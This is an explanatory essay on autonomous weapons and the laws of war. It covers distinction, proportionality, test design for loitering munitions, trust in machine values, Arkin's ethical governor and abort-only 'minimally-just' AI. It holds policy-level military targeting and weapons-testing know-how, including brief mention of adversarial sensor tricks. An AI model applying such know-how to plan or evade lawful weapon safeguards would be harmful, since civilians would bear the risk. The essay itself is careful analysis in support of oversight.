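# Trusting that an autonomous weapon will respect the laws of war: what testing can show

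## What must a weapon's users respect, and who has to trust it?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Warships have carried simple ones for decades to fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. Newer designs search wide areas of land for vehicles, and many use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data instead of a programmer's instructions. Armed forces want autonomous weapons because they are fast and can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to the operator.

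A soldier trusts a rifle because it does the same thing every time. A weapon that selects its own targets may face situations in which nobody has tested it, and the person who launches it may not know what it will strike, where or when. Should anyone trust such a weapon to stay within the laws of war, and what tests could justify that trust? We start with the law because it determines what counts as a wrong target.

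### The rules for attacks

*Jus in bello* (Latin for "law in war") governs how people fight once a war has begun, whoever started it and for whatever reason. Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. Most of the rules that matter for choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross summarises the law in its casebook, saying that fighters must use only lawful weapons and tactics, aim only at lawful targets, and even then not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

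The rule about targets is called distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

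Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to count as a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A bridge or a mobile phone mast may meet it one week, while the enemy depends on it, and not the next. The same object can therefore become a lawful target, or stop being one, without looking any different, which is a problem for any machine that identifies targets by their appearance.

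Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker in doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, must likewise presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. Read closely, this covers doubt about how the enemy is using a house, not doubt about whether the thing on the screen is a house. The duty to verify, described below, probably matters more for the second kind of doubt. The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt begins.

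The law gives some people and things specific protection. Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977) forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is unable to fight because of wounds or sickness, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The prohibition also covers people whom the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse. Ambulances and other medical transports have had specific protection since the nineteenth century, and the 1977 treaty extended it to civilian ones in all circumstances (ICRC, 2017).

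Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule allows some civilian deaths. Whether an attack complies depends on what the attacker could expect before the strike, so a bad outcome alone does not make it unlawful.

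Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and to refrain from a disproportionate attack. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, but the treaty does not specify who must stop it. The question hardly arises with a rifle, since the shooter is looking at the target. But when a munition strikes six hours after launch, nobody may be looking, and then only the software can detect a red cross on the side of the vehicle.

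All these duties fall on people and states. Article 44(2) obliges every combatant to comply with the law, and Article 43(1) requires armed forces to have a disciplinary system that enforces it. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the obligations apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. He adds that the United States never joined the Protocol but is still bound by distinction and proportionality under customary law.

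A weapon has no legal obligations, so calling one "constrained by distinction" is shorthand. The phrase can only mean that engineers built the weapon, and that commanders and operators use it, so that its users meet their own obligations. The constraint can be in the software or in the orders. A crude target recogniser may be lawful to use over an empty desert, while a much better one may be unlawful to use over a city.

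### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system. The usual definition follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition depends entirely on who selects the target and does not mention artificial intelligence.

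In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the individual target or the specific group of targets, and the machine may do everything else, including tracking the target and timing the shot. The department counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A homing munition that an operator fires at a column of vehicles scouts have already found is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches the district for any armoured vehicle is autonomous, though the hardware might be much the same.

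Autonomous weapons vary widely. At one end is a ship's defensive gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. The term for this in the U.S. Department of Defense directive is "operator-supervised". Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that two larger American systems, the Aegis combat system on Navy ships and the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, have modes with varying levels of autonomy. Such defences mostly target aircraft and missiles in a small area, and the engagement is over in seconds or minutes.

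The loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area before it attacks, is at the other end. An autonomous one may strike hours or days after launch and miles from where it started, with or without anyone watching.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains three phrases that testers use to describe the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the machine and steps in when necessary. With a human "out of the loop", nobody oversees the decision. One weapon may move between all three in a single mission, for instance when the enemy jams its radio link, so testers also have to examine the transitions.

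### A munition over a road with buses and ambulances

Trumbull uses a hypothetical case to illustrate most of the difficulties. A loitering munition circles over a set area for a set time until its sensors find an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into the vehicle and explodes. In tests, it recognised armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time, but it also mistook one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

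How bad that is depends on the traffic. Suppose vehicles pass under the munition at random. If buses and armoured vehicles are equally common, the chance that the strike hits a bus is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about one in eleven. If there are ten buses for every armoured vehicle, the same weapon, with the same test results, has a 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.99) chance of hitting a bus, or slightly more than half.

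Trumbull argues that a commander can reduce the risk without changing the software. The commander can launch at night, when a school bus is unlikely to have children in it, or find the schools, where the buses park, and program the munition to stay at least 500 feet away from them. If armoured vehicles are driving through a town, the commander can choose a smaller warhead so that a strike on the right target kills fewer bystanders. With these limits, Trumbull says, the operator may still not know when or where the munition will strike, but that matters much less.

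This works because school buses keep regular hours and are parked overnight in known places. It mostly fails for ambulances in the same area, because they drive at night and go towards the fighting, and a protective circle around the hospital doesn't cover them on the road. Some armies build ambulances on armoured hulls, so an emblem painted on the side may be all that distinguishes a specially protected vehicle from a lawful target. A smaller warhead doesn't help if it hits the ambulance itself. The commander can rely on what she knows about buses, but protecting ambulances depends far more on what the munition does when one appears beneath it, including whether it holds fire when its sensors can't tell what the vehicle is.

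### What the commander and the operator each have to judge

In the U.S. Department of Defense directive, an operator is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. Roughly, the commander decides that a unit will use force and sets the aim and the limits. The operator sets up the weapon, launches it, and watches it while there is a link. Both must act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs.

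Before the munition flies, the commander has to judge whether armoured vehicles are likely to be in the area and what destroying one is worth. She needs to know who else uses those roads at those hours. She has to set how long the munition may search and over how much ground, and choose its warhead. She also has to judge whether tonight's conditions resemble the test conditions, because the test results may not hold if they don't.

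The commander's hardest judgement is proportionality. Trumbull imagines a munition with 24 hours to search a grid of 100 square miles for tanks. It might find a tank in an open field with no civilians nearby, or in a busy street. A commander who sends a pilot can leave some of the judgement to the pilot, but a commander who launches this munition must make one judgement that holds for every strike it could make. She can do this only if the weapon is tightly limited in time and area, and American policy requires such limits. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within them must end it or obtain further input from the operator. Scharre concludes that the Department of Defense cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

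The operator has to check whether the target type, boundaries and time limit in the software match the commander's order, and whether the weapon is reporting any faults. She needs to know whether the display will show her enough to tell that something is going wrong, and whether there is a working way to call off the attack. She also has to understand the weapon's weak points well enough to go back to the commander and object.

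Neither of them can tell by inspecting the weapon whether its software will distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle in tonight's rain. They depend on people who tested the weapon months or years earlier.

### Testing, trust and trustworthiness

Developmental testing, done while engineers are still building and changing the weapon, shows whether the parts, and then the whole, meet their specifications, and where they fail. Operational testing checks whether military users can carry out their mission with the weapon, in conditions as close to real use as testers can manage and against people who play the enemy. Simulation runs the weapon's software, or a model of the weapon, through situations too numerous, rare or dangerous to stage. Its results can be no more accurate than the model, so American policy requires testers to check each model and approve it for a specific use.

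Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks a system against its written specification, from validation, which checks it against what its users need. The munition could pass every verification test and still be unfit for its mission if nobody included ambulances in the specification.

A munition that never fires would never hit an ambulance, but it would also be useless, so testers can't settle the matter just by making a weapon less likely to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. Under the directive, testing and training together must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. Scharre points out that the 2012 version said "ensure" instead, and that the new wording is a softer requirement.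 Weapons reviewers and senior officials decide what is sufficient.

Confidence in this sense is easy to confuse with how soldiers feel about the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes trust, which is personal and varies with experience, education, training and personality, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. A crew may trust a poor weapon because it has never failed in front of them, or refuse a good one after hearing a single bad story about it. Tests provide direct evidence of trustworthiness. They should also affect trust, but only if the results reach the people who launch the weapon and those people believe them. Besides operators and commanders, the guidebook includes maintainers, engineers, allies and testers among those who must understand an autonomous system well enough to do their jobs.

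Philosophers as much as testers must consider whether sound trust can rest only on steady past performance or also on knowledge of what governs a weapon's choices. The guidebook lists practical criteria for trustworthiness, starting with effective performance, followed by safety, security, reliability, availability and ease of maintenance. The system must also be understandable, report problems it cannot handle, and come under human control when it fails on any of these criteria. Respect for the law of war is not a separate item, so it has to be part of what testers count as effective and safe, which depends on requirements written before the first test.

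## Can a weapon have values that give grounds for trust?

A good test record may not be enough to justify trust in an autonomous weapon. Heather Roff, who works on the ethics of war, and David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, argue in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that soldiers need a deeper kind of trust in such a weapon than in a rifle, and that armed forces currently give them no way to develop it. Their argument has four steps.

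### From predictable equipment to unpredictable weapons

A soldier can trust her rifle simply because it behaves consistently. The explanation for why it fires is purely mechanical, and she doesn't need to know it. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, a set of slides for a talk, Roff and Danks call this "thin" trust and limit it to known contexts. A plainer name is reliability-based trust, because it rests on knowing what a system will do from how predictably it has behaved in those contexts.

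The second step is that an autonomous weapon in a changing battle is not predictable enough for this kind of trust. Roff and Danks are considering a weapon that selects and engages targets, responds to shifts in context, and makes plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. It may do something new in a familiar situation, or adapt to a situation nobody foresaw. In *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview with the software magazine Increment, Danks gives the example of someone who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or what it will treat as hostile. He says people can no longer trust a system once they cannot predict whether it will do what they intended.

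This class of weapon is narrower than the one in the U.S. Department of Defense directive. Trumbull's loitering munition is autonomous under the directive, but it does not plan in this way. The second step holds for the munition only in part, because its flight may be quite predictable, but nobody can predict which vehicles will pass beneath it or be sure how its software will classify an unusual one. The slides describe weapons that plan this way as probably near-future. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports rapid development and deployment of AI-augmented weapons in recent years, but a weapon can use AI to recognise targets without planning.

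The third step is that soldiers do trust one another in situations nobody has rehearsed. Battle changes too quickly for training to cover everything, so a soldier can't count on having seen her comrade face the same situation. She relies on knowing why he acts: what he cares about, what he believes and how he tends to respond. If she knows he won't shoot people who surrender, she can expect him to hold fire in a village neither of them has seen, even if the people there surrender in a way no instructor demonstrated. The slides call this "thick" trust. It corresponds to values-based trust, which rests on knowing which considerations govern a system's choices and can therefore extend to new conditions.

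Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers who cannot predict an autonomous weapon from its record need to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions. Armed forces don't currently buy weapons, train soldiers or deploy either in ways that would provide this understanding, and ordinary talk of reasons and desires may not fit a machine at all, particularly one that learns. Roff and Danks propose a specialist handler, training with the whole unit, and a new way of developing and buying weapons. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, an official British training card for people who develop military AI, summarises their argument and links it to the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI.

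### Why more autonomy can mean less trust

Roff and Danks also conclude, in what they call a paradox, that soldiers will trust a weapon less the more autonomy it has. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that a weapon can cope with situations its designers did not foresee, but a test record covers only the situations that testers thought to include. As more of the weapon's work falls outside that record, the record gives soldiers less reason to trust it. A recruit also becomes less predictable as her sergeant gives her more freedom, but by then the unit has got to know her, which it has not done with the weapon.

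Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, put Roff and Danks's two grounds for trust into one formula. In simplified notation, trust in another agent to perform some action is

T = αR + βK

where R is the trust that its past behaviour supports, K is the trust that knowledge of the agent supports, and α and β are weights. If there is no past behaviour to draw on, R can be zero, and then all the trust has to come from K. Roff and Danks in effect claim that an autonomous weapon in a new situation scores low on both. If so, the paradox is not a law of nature, since it would disappear if someone found a way to raise K. They restrict it themselves to near-future weapons.

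Chhogyal and colleagues calculate K by counting the values two agents share and subtracting the number of the first agent's values that conflict with the second's. This measure is too crude for a weapon. A munition that shared a commander's concern for speed and for saving ammunition, but worked against her concern for ambulances, would get a positive score of 2 − 1 = 1. The method also assumes that programmers wrote the values in explicitly, so that there is a list to compare. A target recogniser trained on example images has no such list, and many philosophers would deny that it has any values to list.

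### Trust and reliance

Some people would object to the word "trust" before considering whether a weapon can have values. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their good will, "as distinct from their dependable habits", a passage that *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) quotes. On this view, nobody can trust a weapon, because it has no will.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues about AI in general that people can rely on it but cannot trust it. In the philosophical accounts he draws on, a person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. On most accounts she could also feel betrayed, and she expects the other to act from good will or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions. But a lift that breaks down may disappoint its passengers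 but can't betray them, and software doesn't care about anyone or bear responsibility.

One of Ryan's examples, taken from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal action. The staff may find him reliable, but they have no reason to think him trustworthy. Ryan uses the case to separate trust from reliance, but it also shows that reliance can have different grounds. An employee who knows only the employer's record would expect the good treatment to continue anywhere, while a colleague who knows he fears the courts would expect it to stop on a business trip to a country where the staff couldn't sue him. Neither trusts him in Ryan's sense, but only the colleague can predict his behaviour in new conditions. Similarly, an engineer can rely on a new bridge before any lorry crosses it because she knows the design and the steel.

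*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) says it is unclear what "trusting" AI means beyond mere reliance. A reasonable answer is that it means knowing what governs the system, though one could still call this better-informed reliance. Ryan can keep the word "trust" for people, and Roff and Danks need to give up little except the word "interpersonal", which they use for the deeper trust they want. That word fits badly with their remark that these weapons lack human beliefs and desires and are not moral agents. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines trust in AI as certain expectations about its behaviour, without reference to intention or morality in the machine. Values-based trust can meet that definition as well as reliability-based trust can.

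Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy may shift responsibility away from the people who made and used it, and this worry is harder to set aside. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that engineers build military robots that can interpret and respond to human blame. Such a robot might be easier to correct after a mistake, but the people who launched it would still have to answer for what it did to the ambulance.

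### Trusting the people behind the weapon

Ryan accepts that we can trust the people and organisations behind a technology. He says buyers on eBay rely on the website's software but trust the company to deal fairly with them. An operator might likewise say that she relies on the munition and trusts its makers, its testers and her commanders. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) quotes a definition of trust in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. This definition fits the operator well, since she wasn't there to monitor the tests. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds that the public has to trust the armed forces, and that allies need confidence in each other's weapons.

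This convincingly explains whom the operator would hold responsible, but it only partly explains her grounds for launching. Suppose an honest and careful test organisation has flown the munition 500 times over desert ranges, but never with an ambulance on the road. The operator can rely on what the testers know, but they know nothing about how the munition responds to ambulances. An institution can pass evidence to people who could not have gathered it themselves, but someone in the institution must first have evidence about the weapon.

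### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons that would stand even if every institution did its job. The first is that moral judgement can't be reduced to rules that a computer could follow, so a machine will make moral mistakes as well as factual ones. The second is that an autonomous weapon can't act for reasons at all, and so can't act for the right ones. This objection is meant to apply even to a machine that never makes a mistake. To show that reasons matter, they give the example of a racist who joins the army for the chance to kill members of a group he hates. The war happens to be just, and he attacks only lawful targets, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him because he kills for the wrong reasons.

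Purves and colleagues consider this a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They accept that a landmine able to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets would, in that respect, be morally better than an ordinary one.

The objection may well be right about the morality of killing, but it does not help a commander predict whether a munition will hit an ambulance. A soldier who spares civilians out of boredom has still complied with the principle of distinction. Motives also matter in practice, though, because they are evidence of what a soldier will do next. Officers would have a practical reason not to send a racist soldier, because they would expect him to stop obeying the rules when nobody was watching or when the next village belonged to the group he hates.

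A machine can have a similar defect without having motives. Suppose the munition spares every ambulance in its tests, but only because they are white, like all the ambulances in its training images. It may well strike an ambulance that an army has painted green. Engineers can look for this kind of fault without deciding whether a machine can have reasons.

The objection about rules is harder to answer, particularly for proportionality. No sensor can detect that the expected civilian deaths are excessive, and nobody has written a formula for deciding when they are. The best reply is probably to leave that judgement to the commander, who can make it before launch if the weapon's limits are tight enough, and to give the munition only narrower tasks, such as detecting whether a vehicle carries a red cross.

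### What limits on use leave open

Limits on how a weapon is used may make it unnecessary to know about its values. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes that AI developers usually describe the relationship between people and machines in terms of trust, which allows for some uncertainty about what the machine will do, while lawyers usually ask whether people can keep control of it. From the lawyers' point of view, a commander who confines a weapon to a small area, a short time and one type of target has made it predictable again. If they are right, the second step of Roff and Danks's argument fails.

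The law supports this approach. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that combatants must be able to control a weapon's effects, so using an egregiously unpredictable one would be impermissible. Danks partly agrees. In the Increment interview, he says a person should make a go or no-go decision before the mission starts, because it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards. He also doubts that anyone in a military chain of command would want to use a truly unpredictable system, since whoever deployed it would be responsible for a failure.

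Limits on use may well be enough for a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea. For the munition over the road, they reduce how often it faces a difficult case but don't improve how it handles one. Suppose 24 ambulances use the road each day, evenly spaced. If the commander cuts the search from a full day to one hour, the munition will meet about one ambulance instead of up to 24, but it will be just as likely to mistake that one for an armoured vehicle.

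Conditions can also change inside the limits. Danks says that engineers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building systems that recognise their context or notice when it changes. The enemy will try to cause such changes. He says that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make the software in many self-driving vehicles read it as a speed limit sign, and he expects that an adversary could find a similar trick for any weapon. A commander could tighten the limits further, but limits that kept out every surprise would also remove much of the reason for using an autonomous weapon.

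So Roff and Danks's conclusion is too broad if it covers every weapon that selects its own targets. Trust based on a weapon's values matters more the more choice its limits leave it. The ship's gun has very little choice, while a munition that searches public roads for hours has a good deal.

### How an artefact can embody a value

Values-based trust in a weapon makes sense only if the weapon has something that deserves to be called a value. In *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2020), Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, gives an account of values that does not require an artefact to have a mind. An artefact embodies a value if its makers designed it for that value and if using it properly promotes the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety in this sense, because engineers designed it to keep out floods and it does so as a result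 of their design.

Van de Poel separates the value an artefact embodies from the value its designers intended and the value people realise when they use it. Suppose a manufacturer adds an "ethics module" to a munition, but the module never affects whether the munition fires. The manufacturer intended respect for civilians, but the munition does not embody it. Another munition spares ambulances because its fuse is faulty. It does not embody the value either, because the effect doesn't come from its design. A third manufacturer successfully trains its munition to hold fire when it detects a protective emblem. That munition embodies at least part of what distinction requires, though a commander who launches it in thick fog may fail to realise the value.

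Software that learns complicates the account. Van de Poel treats an AI system as a combination of machines, people and institutions, and he warns that a system which adapts to its surroundings may lose a value that its designers built in. A munition might embody respect for the red cross when it is first fielded but not after a software update. The condition about design is also hard to apply to machine learning, because engineers choose the training data and the goal but don't write the resulting rule. They may not get the tendency they intended, or they may get a useful one they didn't intend. A commander mainly needs to know whether the tendency is there and whether it will last. A reliable tendency that arose by accident would protect an ambulance as well as a designed one, so the design history matters to her mainly as evidence about the tendency, and it is good evidence if the engineers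 kept proper records.

### Values as dispositions

Philosophers call a tendency of this kind a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Fragility is a fact about how the glass would behave, including in situations that haven't happened, and the glass doesn't need a mind to have it.

Wood compares a Labrador trained for hunting with one trained to guide a blind person. Both will fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog runs straight for it with little regard for obstacles, while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is not in danger. The two might look much the same on an empty lawn, but the difference in their training shows when fetching the object quickly would put someone at risk.

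Here, a weapon's values are its stable dispositions to respond to legally relevant facts, such as that a vehicle is an ambulance or that a soldier is surrendering. A weapon responds to a fact if the fact affects whether it fires. The response is stable if it stays the same under legally irrelevant changes, such as a different paint colour or a wet road. For example, a munition is disposed to respect the red cross if it would attack an enemy armoured vehicle but hold fire on an otherwise identical vehicle carrying the emblem as an ambulance. The test includes the vehicle without the emblem because a munition that never fired would also spare the ambulance.

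A weapon has access to these facts only through its sensors, which may be wrong or show too little. Its values therefore include abstention, which means holding fire or handing the decision to a person when its evidence about a target is insufficient. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish performance trust (whether something is capable and reliable) from moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). He argues that a weapon that strikes less reliably may be more ethical if it passes up strikes because its designers built in restraint to protect civilians. A tester who counted only successful strikes would rate this weapon lower for its restraint.

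Testers can look for a weapon's dispositions from the outside by changing the relevant facts and watching whether it fires. Wood thinks it need not matter if nobody understands the software, because people are opaque too and we trust them anyway. If an opaque system always held back when targets were unclear, he thinks we might reasonably call it ethical, though he admits the word is awkward for a machine.

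The comparison with people is less reassuring than Wood suggests. A soldier who has seen a comrade hold fire once or twice can infer a good deal, because the two have the same kind of mind and the same training. A target recogniser may depend on a cue that no human would think of, such as the colour of the road behind the vehicle, and a handful of good results would not rule this out. Testers will need to vary far more conditions for the munition than a sergeant would for a recruit, although they don't have to show that it has a mind.

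## How can a rule such as distinction be turned into something a test can check?

A soldier can follow the order "attack only lawful targets" as it stands, but a tester can't mark it passed or failed until someone has decided what the munition must see, how it must respond, and how often it may be wrong. Statements of principle leave those decisions open. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt propose eleven ethical principles for the design of military AI, but a munition designed to them could strike an ambulance without anyone being able to show which line of its specification it had broken. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a contribution to a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) calls for test measures and scenarios that include the facts on which humanitarian law depends, and warns that people can read a requirement such as "predictability" in several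 ways.

### From a value to a pass or a fail

One method is Van de Poel's "value hierarchy", which Verdiesen (2024) applies to weapons in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Delft. The value is at the top, followed by norms, which describe in general terms what the weapon should be able to do, and then design requirements. A norm must be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement must be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve that aim.

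Verdiesen's example starts from accountability and derives from it a norm that decision-making be transparent. One requirement under that norm is that the weapon can display the sensor images it used to tell combatants from non-combatants.

Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the upper ones. Verdiesen notes that "safety" means one thing for a military drone over an empty region and another for 300 drones flying in formation over a football stadium, which would need stricter distance limits and probably different rotors. A new setting therefore needs new norms, even if the value and the machine stay the same.

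The last step, from requirement to measure, comes from a method called the Glass Box. People first write requirements for observable behaviour. Then they, or a program, check whether the machine met each one, without looking at its internal logic. For example, they can use a flight log to check whether a drone stayed below its maximum height. If the drone met the requirements under a norm, it complied with that norm. The checker then uses compliance with the norms to judge whether the drone upheld the value behind them.

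A log can't show in the same way whether a target was lawful. *Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on eleven interviews with Dutch military staff, finds that the Glass Box is of limited use for distinction, proportionality and necessity. The log may record that the munition struck a vehicle at ten past two, but someone still has to establish what the vehicle was. Testers on a range know this because they put the vehicle there, but after a real strike there may be little left to examine.

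Verdiesen also repeats a warning from Van de Poel and his colleague Peter Kroes that nobody can measure a value objectively, because choosing the measure requires another value judgement. She uses the hierarchy as a guide and does not apply it strictly to specify and test a weapon. The warning applies to distinction too, though less than to accountability, because distinction has a treaty text and a body of legal argument. Kroes and Van de Poel recommend relying on such sources, which for them are legal definitions, existing codes and earlier design experience.

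### The hierarchy for a munition over a road

For the loitering munition, the value is respect for the people the law protects. The norm is to attack only military objectives that have no special protection, and to hold fire when in doubt. The requirements follow the order in which the software works.

The munition has to detect vehicles, and any protective emblem on them, from a stated height and in stated weather. Testers should count missed vehicles and missed emblems separately, because a munition that misses a vehicle loses a target, but one that detects the vehicle and misses its red cross may kill the patients inside.

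Next, the software has to classify what it has detected as an enemy armoured vehicle, a medical vehicle, a bus or something else. Calling a bus a lorry lowers an ordinary classification score but does no harm, because the munition attacks neither. A measure of distinction should therefore count only the mistakes that lead to an attack on something protected or prevent an attack on a lawful target.

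Doubt needs a definition that a machine can apply. Recognition software usually gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and engineers can set a threshold below which the munition must treat the vehicle as doubtful. Testers have to check these scores against known vehicles, because a label with a score of 0.95 is not necessarily right 95 percent of the time. Engineers can also define doubt by what the munition's sensors have captured. For example, a vehicle might count as doubtful until the sensors have captured its roof and both sides, because the emblem could be on any of them.

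Finally, the munition has to hold fire when there is doubt about whether a target is lawful, and this requirement needs its own test scenes. Suppose testers cover the side of an ordinary enemy troop carrier with mud, so that nobody could tell from the air whether it carries an emblem, and the munition holds fire. The result is a missed target if testers score by the vehicle's true identity, but a correct abstention if they score by the available evidence. Scoring by the evidence is closer to the law, under which attackers are judged by what they could have known at the time. Testers have to choose the scoring method before the first flight, or they will be tempted to pick whichever suits the result.

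An invented example shows how much the test result depends on the measure. Testers fly the munition over 1,000 vehicles: 200 enemy armoured vehicles, 50 armoured ambulances, and 750 buses and other civilian vehicles. They run the test twice, changing only the score the software requires before it attacks.

| Measure | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy armoured vehicles not attacked | 10 of 200 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
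| Ambulances attacked | 5 of 50 (10%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 15 of 750 (2%) | 3 of 750 (0.4%) |
| Wrong attacks among all attacks | 20 of 210 (9.5%) | 4 of 154 (2.6%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 946 of 1,000 (94.6%) |

With the stricter threshold, the munition attacks 4 protected vehicles instead of 20, but its overall accuracy falls because it also passes up 40 more lawful targets. An official who chose the version with the highest accuracy would buy the one that hits more ambulances. A requirement for distinction therefore has to limit each kind of error separately. The people who write the requirement have to decide whether hitting one ambulance in fifty is acceptable, since that can't be calculated, and they ought to put their names to the decision.

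### A governor that blocks unlawful shots

Engineers can also write the legal rules into the weapon itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues did this in a prototype "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out.

It first turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". It then compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks the shot if any prohibition applies. Otherwise, it checks whether the orders require an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the shot if they don't. If neither check blocks the shot, it searches the available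 weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others.

To decide how much harm is too much, the prototype used a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage. For example, at the second level of necessity, the governor permitted low collateral damage but not medium. Arkin and his colleagues described the values as purely hypothetical.

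They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scene, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted zone, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a point to release the weapon that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

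The design helps testers because they can feed the governor any set of statements and check whether it blocks the shot. When it does, it reports which prohibition applied. But its designers assumed that the sensors would identify targets accurately and attach a reliable measure of uncertainty. If the munition's recogniser labels an armoured ambulance as a troop carrier with high confidence, the statement "medical vehicle" never reaches the governor. No prohibition is triggered, so the governor allows the shot even though its logic works correctly. A test of the governor alone would miss this error, so testers have to start from the image.

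It is also unclear whether anyone has fielded such a device. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he got little or no feedback after handing in a project, and that only the Department of Defense could say whether it meant to use the design.

### An AI that can only withhold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, consider Arkin's design too ambitious because reasoning about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, requires complex software in which fatal errors can easily arise. They propose "minimally-just" AI, which recognises a short list of things that a weapon must not strike: protective symbols, protected sites, signs of surrender, and people who are out of the fight. A human targeting process still chooses the target. If the weapon then detects something on the list that the targeting process did not expect, it disobeys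 the order and aborts.

Such a device never starts an attack, so its errors have limited consequences. A false alarm stops a strike needlessly. If the device overlooks an emblem, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the device, unless commanders have begun to take more risks because they rely on it. Testers can count both errors by flying the weapon at vehicles with and without emblems and recording how often it aborts.

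The short list is also the approach's main limit. A school bus and a farmer's lorry are protected because they are civilian, not because they carry an emblem or belong to a special category. A device that looks only for listed symbols and sites would let a strike on either go ahead. This matters less for the weapons Galliott and Scholz start from, whose targets people have chosen. A munition that searches a road by itself would still need a recogniser that can identify lawful targets, with all the errors in the table above.

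An enemy could also paint a red cross on a tank. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is a war crime and fairly easy to expose by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. In their design, a weapon responds only to *unexpected* emblems, so targeteers who have already identified an emblem as fake can still attack.

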